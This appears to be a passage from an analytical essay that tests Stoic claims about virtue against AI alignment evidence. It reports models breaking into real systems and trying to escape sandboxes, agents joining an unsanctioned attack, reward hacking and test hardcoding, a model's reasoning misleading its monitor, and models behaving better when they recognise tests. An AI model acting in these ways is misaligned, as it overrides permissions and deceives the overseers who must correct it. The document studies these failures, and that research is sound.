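The simplest explanation is that new training overwrites old training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that emergent misalignment may be linked to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. That loss would include what it learned about safety. On this view, how aligned a model is depends on how much of its safety training survives. Further training should erase some of it even if the new examples are harmless, and the faults that appear should be ones the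 model had before its safety training.

Forgetting probably plays some part, since harmless training can weaken a model's safety somewhat. But it can't be the main cause. Training on secure code should cause roughly as much forgetting as training on insecure code, yet it didn't produce the same misconduct. Betley and colleagues also trained a base model, which had no safety training to forget. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. Forgetting also can't explain why a few hundred good examples improved Del Pinal and colleagues' model on other topics.

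The persona explanation covers the most evidence because it accounts for the spread of both good and bad habits, but it has critics. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether habits spread to a question because the original model represents it as similar to the training data. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, a question's distance from the training data predicted whether it would get a harmful answer. The pattern was different when the researchers told a model to be evil, which counts against a general switch to an evil persona. Similarity would also help explain why fishing trips and code templates bring out bad conduct.

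These explanations are compatible. The same round of fine-tuning could shift a model toward a worse character, make it less consistent at playing any character, and undo some of its safety training.

### How much one flaw tells us

The weak form of the unity premise is well supported. When researchers trained models to change one behavior, many other behaviors changed too, in models from several companies and after many kinds of training. This is better evidence than a correlation between traits across finished models, because the controls show that the content of the training caused the other changes.

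A model that behaves badly in one way doesn't necessarily behave badly in others. Models that offered harmful suggestions unprompted still refused harmful requests, and models that put poison in fish recipes gave normal advice on subjects unrelated to the sea. The connection between traits can also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers. If one bad trait entailed the rest, such details shouldn't matter.

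The Stoics thought that virtues are connected because they depend on each other logically. If the persona explanation is right, a model's traits are instead connected because it learned from human writing, in which people who sabotage their clients tend to be unpleasant in other ways too. That connection could be strong for some traits and weak for others, and training on different text might change it.

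The Stoic view of fools doesn't predict that good habits will spread, because a fool with no virtue has nothing good in one part of their character that could improve another. Del Pinal and colleagues' model resembled such a fool, giving harmful answers to 92% of requests. Training it on a few hundred examples about harassment made it much better on other subjects, though still far from perfect. A Stoic could call this progress without virtue, as with the progressor. But the unity premise was meant to show that partial goodness is worthless while any flaw remains, whereas here a partial improvement in one area brought partial improvements in others.

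A developer who finds one flaw in a system has reason to look for others. In the example of the 100 systems, learning that a system lies raises the chance that it flatters from 20% to 60%. That makes a test for flattery well worth running, but a developer who skips the test and assumes that every liar flatters will be wrong about eight of the 20 liars. Good results on some traits are similarly limited evidence about others, and they are weakest as evidence about the traits that follow the general trend least closely. Deception and help with weapons are two of these, so developers should test for them directly, however well a model does on everything else.

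## Whether step-by-step training makes good conduct firm

A developer who tests a model for deception and finds none has learned only how the model behaves now, in that kind of test. According to the firmness premise, good conduct short of full alignment is unstable, so a model that behaves well today may stop when it meets an obstacle, takes on an unfamiliar job or goes through more training.

Developers improve their models in steps, so we can check whether the improvements last under pressure and carry over to situations that the training didn't cover. If good conduct keeps vanishing, that supports the premise that partial alignment is unstable, and if it holds, that counts against it.

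Suppose two models both behave well on 99% of ordinary tasks, but when a task can't be done honestly, one still behaves well 90% of the time and the other only 20%. Neither is perfectly firm, but the first is much firmer than the second. If models can differ like this, then imperfect conduct is not all equally unreliable. The example does support the more cautious claim that a good everyday record isn't enough reason to rely on a model.

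### Scores from one model to the next

Anthropic's system cards compare each new Claude model with earlier ones. In late 2025, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behavior. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a similarly low overall rate, although Anthropic saw some kinds of misbehavior increase. In April, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier model. But in June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only roughly comparable to the older Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 5 did better than both on a variety of measures in Anthropic's automated audit.

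The next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, though still better than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that it went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to believe people who said they had permission. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

So the scores have improved over the year, with some setbacks. The setbacks aren't good evidence for the firmness premise, because they don't show one model losing virtues it once had. Successive models are more like siblings whose parents have learned from raising the older ones than like one pupil growing up. If a younger sibling behaves badly, that doesn't show that the older one's manners were shallow.

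Better scores on a familiar test may also be weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail in some simulated office scenarios. A later post on its Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on those scenarios but new failures in other simulated jobs, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. When Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Opus 4.6 that represents this recognition, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

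### Break-ins that the tests didn't predict

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Each exercise had a fictional scenario in which the model had to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

Mythos 5's case worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The two faults Anthropic identified in the incidents were recklessness and "biased reasoning", which means reading the evidence in whatever way favors carrying on with the task.

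The company's tests before release had not warned it that Mythos 5 was capable of misconduct this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Afterward, Anthropic built simulated versions of such situations and ran several models through them. In one, the model has to capture hidden data, but the only way to do so is to go outside the permitted targets. In another, it has an ordinary software job that it can't finish without breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it works in. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the first test and how often it tried to escape in the second, with the models in roughly the order of their release:

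| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6, which is several months older. The sandbox column shows a much clearer improvement over time, ending with Mythos 5.1, which never tried to escape. But Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of the hacking exercises, so it had become firm about staying in the sandbox but less firm about avoiding harm while hacking.

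We shouldn't read too much into the exact figures. An AI auditor ran these simulations and tried to bring out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. Anthropic also warns against using them to rank the models precisely. Whenever one of the newer models did serious harm, it had first stated, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

That last point makes the results less alarming, but it doesn't excuse them. Mythos 5 had said the same thing on the real internet, where it was false. If a model behaves well only when it thinks its actions are real, it may do harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Many models do much of their training in simulated settings, which Anthropic suggests may incline them to assume a simulation whenever they're unsure. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they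 did, they were less likely to do serious harm.

### What training builds up and wears down

Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly. It wrote 12 scenarios, ran each five times, and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Most models from the Claude 4 series up to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

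The company also tested Opus 5 at three points during its reinforcement learning. Its average fell from about 4.4 early in training to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late. This is closer to the Stoics' progressor than a series of different models is, because the same model is improving.

It is also good evidence against a strict reading of the firmness premise. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, so it hadn't been training models to do well on this measure. The improvement came from changes made for other reasons and carried over to scenarios that the company wrote later. If good conduct never extended beyond what developers had specifically trained, the models shouldn't have improved on those scenarios.

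Opus 5 got much better in the severe scenarios, but its milder biased reasoning didn't become less common as training went on. This reasoning, such as deciding that a shortcut is within the letter of the rules, appeared in about 2.5% of its training episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how closely it is related to the model's behavior in the severe scenarios.

A separate experiment shows more directly what kind of training helps. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through its reinforcement learning, when its average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 (1 is perfect), and continued training it with a wider range of "alignment environments" than the released model had. In one environment of this type, the model gets a task that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and is rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The copy ended at about 2.8,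 while the released model, which continued from the same point, ended at about 4.1. The copy therefore covered more than half the distance from 5.2 to 1, and the released model about a quarter.

This training resembles the sandbox test, where the right action is also to stop at a barrier. That may partly explain why Mythos 5.1 did so well on that test and less well in the hacking exercise, where it had to notice that some targets were off limits and take seriously that they might be real.

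Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises of this sort and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. A developer can therefore make a model's good conduct less firm without seeing much change in the test scores it relies on.

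Training can also weaken good conduct, most obviously when it rewards cheating. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, if a programmer's tests only check that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a model can pass by writing code that always prints 1, 2, 3. If the reward depends only on the test score, training will reinforce this trick just as it would a real solution.

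*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated in ways like this, by changing, skipping or hardcoding the answers to tests. The researchers then measured deception in three other settings: lying about the use of tools, sabotaging oversight and making up facts. GPT-4o became substantially more deceptive in all three, so a narrow bad habit had spread, as it had in the models trained on insecure code. A smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, did so in the first two settings but not the third.

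Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight released models in the table carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason its released models differ in how readily they cross boundaries, though it hasn't confirmed this.

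*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with aligned behavior did not protect it from the broader misalignment that follows from learning to cheat. The documents were meant to let the model learn to exploit faulty tests without becoming bad in other ways. Researchers first trained it on about 56,000 of these made-up documents. They then gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, so that cheating was rewarded.

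This is a point in the Stoics' favor, because they didn't count an isolated belief as knowledge. A model can presumably repeat what it learned about cheating from 56,000 documents, but that learning had too little effect on what it became when it was rewarded for cheating.

### Judgments that give way

Lysis might have given up a correct judgment under interrogation. In several of Anthropic's findings, models also gave up correct judgments, but mostly through their own reasoning.

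During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, piece by piece and without the history, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. So the model could judge the evidence correctly, but failed to when it had a task to finish.

Mythos 5's bad argument that its conduct was harmless also misled a monitor, a model that looks for dangerous conduct. When Anthropic gave the monitor the record of the incident with Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about half with the reasoning removed.

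Another Claude model, Fable 5, described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to take part in it during a business simulation. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had already found similar behavior in models that cheated on its tests even though they could recognize that users didn't want them to.

The Opus 4.7 incident allows us to see how much it took to restore good conduct. This model correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic reran part of the incident with different clues added:

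| What Anthropic added | How often the model acted against the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly always just reading |
| A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more evidence of that made almost no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission made a large one. It evidently had some respect for authorization, but not enough to make it check whether it had permission. Hints that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more willing to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Neither model was firm, but Mythos 5 needed a much stronger reminder than Opus 4.7, so firmness seems to come in degrees.

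In the case that best fits the Stoic view, an unreleased research model broke into outside systems that it believed were part of a replica of the internet. It stopped at once when it realized that its target was a real company. Anthropic then reran the model from the same point many times, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original stop was weak evidence of good character. When Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the same position, it stopped about 14% of the time, and most other models never stopped.

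When this model discovers real victims, it backs off about one time in eighteen. It did so in the original run, and if we had seen only that run, we would have concluded that this was its usual behavior. The model acted appropriately in that run, but with little of the firmness Chrysippus described.

In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models hold consistent moral views at all. They asked three fairly small open models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists about conflicts such as whether to tell the truth when it will do harm, or to be fair when it is inefficient. They wrote three versions of the question for each scenario and outlook. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is required, allowed or forbidden, and the researchers checked each pair for contradictions.

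A model meant to reason as a strict deontologist would contradict itself if it gave one answer that a doctor must always tell a patient the truth and another that the doctor may hide a diagnosis to spare the patient's feelings. The share of answer pairs with a contradiction ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the outlook and the scenario.

Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that models need internal coherence before anyone can meaningfully align them, which is close to what Zeno thought about people and virtue. But their results range widely, so coherence comes in degrees here too. The three versions of each question also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been reasonable. The largest of the three models has about 20 billion weights, so the 78% figure may not apply to leading models.

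Even a perfectly consistent set of answers wouldn't prove that a model acts on them, as Fable 5's price-fixing illustrates.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of its models' hacking skills, using tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned targets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and the reasons they gave.

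A flaw that the test's makers hadn't noticed made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. The agents still aimed for a passing score. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the scoring program, which they thought they would have to fool.

METR found that agents often knew they were doing something their developers didn't intend, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Of 533 agents that had already been in contact with the others for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack.

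There were exceptions, to varying degrees. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another refrained from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it saw a huge ethical risk, but it kept using its unauthorized access. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for private data, and first asked the other agents whether they objected. One of them vetoed the email as manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto. The vetoing agent had the same name as one that had played a leading part in the attack.

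No agent reported the problem to a human. METR searched all the records it had for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. One thought reporting wasn't its job, and another saw nobody to report to and didn't look further.

These agents fell well short of Chrysippus's progressor because they didn't perform the appropriate act. A Stoic would place most of them lower, perhaps in Seneca's lowest class. The single agent that refused is closer to the progressor, but we can't tell how close from one refusal, since the research model that stopped at the right moment would usually have carried on.

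The Stoics denied that people can act against what they think is best. The agent that wrote "We should continue" fits this view, even though it joined an attack that it apparently saw was wrong. It noted one consideration against the attack and two in favor, then concluded that it should go on. On the Stoic view, that conclusion is its real judgment, and its fault was to think that an impossible task and the example of others could outweigh the limits of what it was allowed to do. Teaching models only to recognize when something is out of scope wouldn't correct this, because the agent had already recognized it.

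The example of others may have mattered a good deal. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which organizations made up of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. The agents in July were also loyal to each other. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information that would help the rest, and one did so after others urged it to honor a promise. Loyalty and keeping promises are usually good traits, but here they made the misconduct worse, and the Stoics would not have counted them as virtues without wisdom.

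The incident is strong evidence about those agents in those conditions, but it doesn't show how firm AI conduct is in general. METR studied only agents that had found the others, so the 90% isn't a share of all the agents in the test. It checked whether agents understood that they were out of bounds for only 10 to 30 of them, and it relied heavily on AI systems to read the very long records. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

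METR couldn't run the unreleased model, so it couldn't rerun the events with clearer warnings or without the influence of peers, as Anthropic did with some of its own incidents. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to investigate how the behavior had arisen in training. We therefore don't know whether these agents once had better habits that gave way, or had never learned to stop in a situation like this. Only the first would strictly be a failure of firmness.

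### Falling faults and unsettled conduct

Plutarch could cite plenty of measurable progress here. Biased reasoning fell during Opus 5's training, and the newest models try to escape the sandbox far less often than older ones did. Developers also learn from failures. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests for the faults those incidents had revealed, fixed or removed training exercises that rewarded misconduct, and expanded exercises that teach models to accept limits.

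Some researchers have become more hopeful for this reason. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

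A Stoic would answer that the remaining faults show the good conduct was not firm. Mythos 5 had scored about as well as the much-praised Mythos Preview, but it still broke into real systems when it had an impossible task and an excuse.

This is right about Mythos 5, but it's easy to overgeneralize. Any fault means, by definition, that a model isn't perfectly firm, but it doesn't mean the model's conduct is unsettled everywhere. Someone who panics on ladders may be completely dependable with money. To show that a model's honesty with customers is unreliable, we need evidence from situations where it is under pressure to deceive them, and a hacking exercise provides only a little.

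Developers train models to avoid the failures they find in testing, so the failures that remain will mostly be in situations nobody tested. These will come as a surprise even if models are getting firmer overall. A run of surprising incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing has improved. Lower failure rates on old tests are also weak evidence that models have become firmer in general, because developers have already worked on those situations.

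The most useful evidence comes from running new tests on both old and new models. On this evidence, the strict version of the premise, that all imperfect conduct is equally unstable, is false. Models differ greatly in how much pressure or how clear a reminder it takes to change their conduct. Suitable training makes them firmer, sometimes in situations it wasn't designed for. For example, a copy of Mythos 5 that had extra alignment exercises did better than the released one.

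The evidence supports the modest version well. Models with good records have behaved badly when a task was impossible, when they could treat the situation as unreal, or when other agents were already misbehaving. None of these conditions is unusual. People often give agents tasks that can't be done as described, and agents increasingly work in groups. Until a developer has tested a model under such conditions, the model's record in ordinary use gives little reason to trust it there.

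It's harder to say whether further steps of the same sort will be enough for much more capable models. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, told Transformer that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" while models aren't really superhuman. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it. Anthropic found its fourth incident months after it happened, and only because it searched records that its first search had missed. A more capable model could do more damage in that time, and might be better at finding reasons that satisfy both itself and its monitor.

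## From graded scores to a yes-or-no decision

A developer eventually has to release a model or hold it back, even when the evidence about it is mixed. Tests produce failure rates and degrees of confidence, so somebody has to decide how low the failure rate must be, and how sure of it they must be, before the model is released.

### Two calculations

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing on each action, and its failures are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. It gets through one action safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* actions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

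1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here is what that gives for a model that fails once in a million actions:

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

To keep the chance of at least one failure below 1% over a million actions, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Whether anyone needs a rate that low depends on how much harm a failure does. A pharmacy can tolerate a chatbot that misspells one name in a million, but not one that publishes every patient's records even once.

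The other calculation applies when a model passes *n* independent tests without failing. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 300 times in a million actions. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests don't establish that.

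Together, the two calculations imply that a developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure is at most 1% needs about 300 failure-free tests for each action the model will take. For a million actions, that's 300 million tests.

A failure rate also leaves out what the failures were. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because those are the cases a safety claim has to rule out. If a model fails one of 10,000 tests instead of none, the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from about 3 in 10,000 to about 4.7 in 10,000. But if it failed by trying to disable its monitor, the developer has learned something much more important than the change in that limit.

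### Copies, clusters and unfamiliar uses

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, at least one copy will fail on 63% of days, but hardly ever more than a handful. If all the copies share one flaw and encounter its trigger on the same day, nothing will go wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the other day all 1,000 will fail. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but a hospital with backup systems can handle a few failures at a time much more easily than 1,000 at once.

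The formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure when failures are linked, but it doesn't measure how bad the worst case could be. Großmann adds that an AI system that copies itself could spread a fault to many others, and that competition may favor systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

Linked failures also make a set of tests less informative than it looks. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, a model that handles one version of a situation will probably handle the rest. The developer then has something closer to 100 independent tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, not 0.03%.

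Failures can also be concentrated in particular settings. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs (21%) of one hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody would predict that rate from the model's ordinary work.

An overall rate depends heavily on which situations people count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for break-ins by Claude models. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.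 Neither figure is Claude's failure rate. All four incidents happened in tests that a single partner had built.

Random sampling is a poor way to find such settings. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 ordinary uses, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have a 90% chance of missing it. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) concludes more generally that finite samples systematically miss rare, high-stakes states. Nayebi recommends focusing oversight on the parts of a task that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly. That's sensible, though it requires people to know which parts those are.

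### Tests that the model recognizes

More tests won't help much if the model can tell they are tests. If a model recognizes 99% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only about 100 of 10,000 tests give any evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Even if it passes all 10,000, its failure rate in real use could still be 3%. If it recognizes every test, the developer learns nothing about its behavior elsewhere, however many tests it passes.

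Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues that suggests this is a practical problem. They fine-tuned models on texts that describe how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If reading about evaluations is enough to raise a model's score, part of the score measures familiarity with evaluations. This matters because pre-training text can easily include published descriptions of the tests.

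A higher refusal rate on a benchmark isn't proof of this by itself, since reading about safety tests could also make a model more careful in general. To separate the two, researchers have to make the same request in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines a measure for this called the Safety Validity Gap:

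gap = |compliance rate in setting *a* − compliance rate in setting *b*|

If a model complies with 2% of a set of harmful requests when they look like a benchmark and 12% when they look like real use, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is an absolute value, so a model that behaves worse in tests than in use could have the same one. The researchers therefore also report the signed difference. They compared responses to 200 harmful requests, each presented in several ways, including as an explicit evaluation and as ordinary deployment.

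A gap of zero would be reassuring only if the imitation of real use were convincing, because a model that detects that both versions are tests will behave equally well in both.

### What nobody can certify

If tests can't settle whether a system is aligned, perhaps a mathematical proof could. Programmers can prove that a sorting algorithm will put every possible list in order, without trying them all. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no general procedure can do this for alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. The ideal procedure would have three properties:

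- *Soundness*: it never passes a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it never fails an aligned one.
- *Tractability*: it finishes in a reasonable time, even for large systems.

Any two of these are possible together, but not all three. For example, a procedure that passes everything is complete and very fast, but it isn't sound.

One of the two proofs concerns computation. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For programs that can carry out any computation, no checker can always give the right answer, however long it runs. The first result applies to the language models in use, but Agarwal points out that the second, stronger result doesn't strictly apply to them because they have limited memory and precision.

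The other proof concerns information, and Agarwal illustrates it with simple systems. Each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is above the system's cutoff. It counts as aligned if it says yes to at least 95% of the numbers, so its cutoff has to be 0.05 or lower. A system with a cutoff of 0.04 is aligned and one with a cutoff of 0.06 is not, but their answers differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. Someone who tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get identical answers from both, and so must either pass both, which is unsound, or fail both, which wrongly rejects the aligned one.

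Asking more questions shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. With *n* questions, a sound checker can be forced to reject aligned systems across a range of cutoffs at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. This minimum is 5% of the whole range for nine questions and 0.05% for 999.

But the proof assumes that the aligned systems are wherever the checker doesn't ask. A checker who knows that the line is at 0.05 can ask about 0.05, and that one answer will settle every case except a system exactly on the line. With real AI systems, though, people don't know which inputs are decisive. So the proof is best understood as showing a limit on checking without that knowledge.

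Agarwal's proof applies even when the standard is less than perfection. In the example, a system needs only 95% to pass, and the general definition gives every system a score from 0 to 1 and allows a pass mark below 1. Lowering the standard from "flawless" to "good enough" therefore doesn't make certification possible.

Agarwal describes three kinds of guarantee that are still available:

- Engineers can give up speed and fully verify a small component, such as a controller embedded in a machine.
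- They can give up completeness and prove that the system behaves well on a limited set of inputs. Agarwal did this with a tiny network that had two inputs and 32 units in its middle layer. A fast, sound checker could certify its behavior on 49% of the intended region, but returned no verdict on areas covering 64% or more.
- They can give up soundness and accept a small chance of passing a misaligned system, on the basis of statistics. Every current method of evaluating alignment is of this third kind.

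Großmann describes another proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a model of the world, a written safety specification and a program that checks the AI against both. Its guarantees are only as good as the model and the specification. For example, if the model leaves out a town's water supply, a proof that the system will never harm the town doesn't rule out harm to its water.

These are worst-case results about general procedures, as Großmann also notes, so they don't show that any particular system is hard to check, or that no system is aligned. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five mathematical barriers as proof of "the impossibility of alignment", but a system can be aligned even if no one can verify that it is.

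### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that its models from February to July were safe enough. One part uses graded claims to assess the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. For example, it rates severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all of a model's conduct as "very unlikely", and says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It concludes that the overall risk is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, points out that the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

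Anthropic listed several ways it could be wrong. The models might have hidden abilities, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger, they might recognize tests more often than the company believes, and they might have faults that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find than expected.

METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods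 would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

People often accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. For example, a parent can be sure that a toddler won't rob a bank, without any evidence that the toddler is honest, because a toddler isn't able to. In twenty years the child will be able to, so the parent will need different evidence.

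Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication, though it did neither. The review is therefore good evidence that the report's argument has gaps, but it can't be used to judge how well aligned the models are.

METR had come to similar conclusions before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. When it reviewed a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is real evidence, but evidence that no developer can have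 before the first release.

Confidence based on a system's limited capability may also not last. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't establish a limit from the 38 tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't run a frontier research project on its own for several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

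That month METR also published an assessment of a different danger, that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why the standard rises

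We can see what happens when capability stops providing the safety by splitting the risk into three parts:

risk = chance that the model is badly misaligned × chance that it could then cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

The second and third chances assume that the earlier parts have gone wrong. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Badly misaligned | Capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
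|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A stronger model | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 40 |
| A stronger model that is better aligned | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

The stronger model is as likely to be misaligned as today's, but the risk is 500 times higher. To bring the risk back down by alignment alone, the developer has to make bad misalignment 500 times less likely and have evidence of that. So even if this year's model is aligned enough, an equally well-aligned successor may not be.

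The standard also depends on how much a failure would cost. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot saves it $100,000 a year, and a serious failure would cost $10 million. On average, using the chatbot is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is below 1% a year. If the pharmacy lets the same chatbot dispense the medicines, so that a failure could cost $1 billion, the chance has to be below one in 10,000. The pharmacy then needs a much better chatbot or has to keep a pharmacist at the counter.

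This resembles Swanton's view of "virtuous enough", but a pass mark for use can move in this way whatever "aligned" means.

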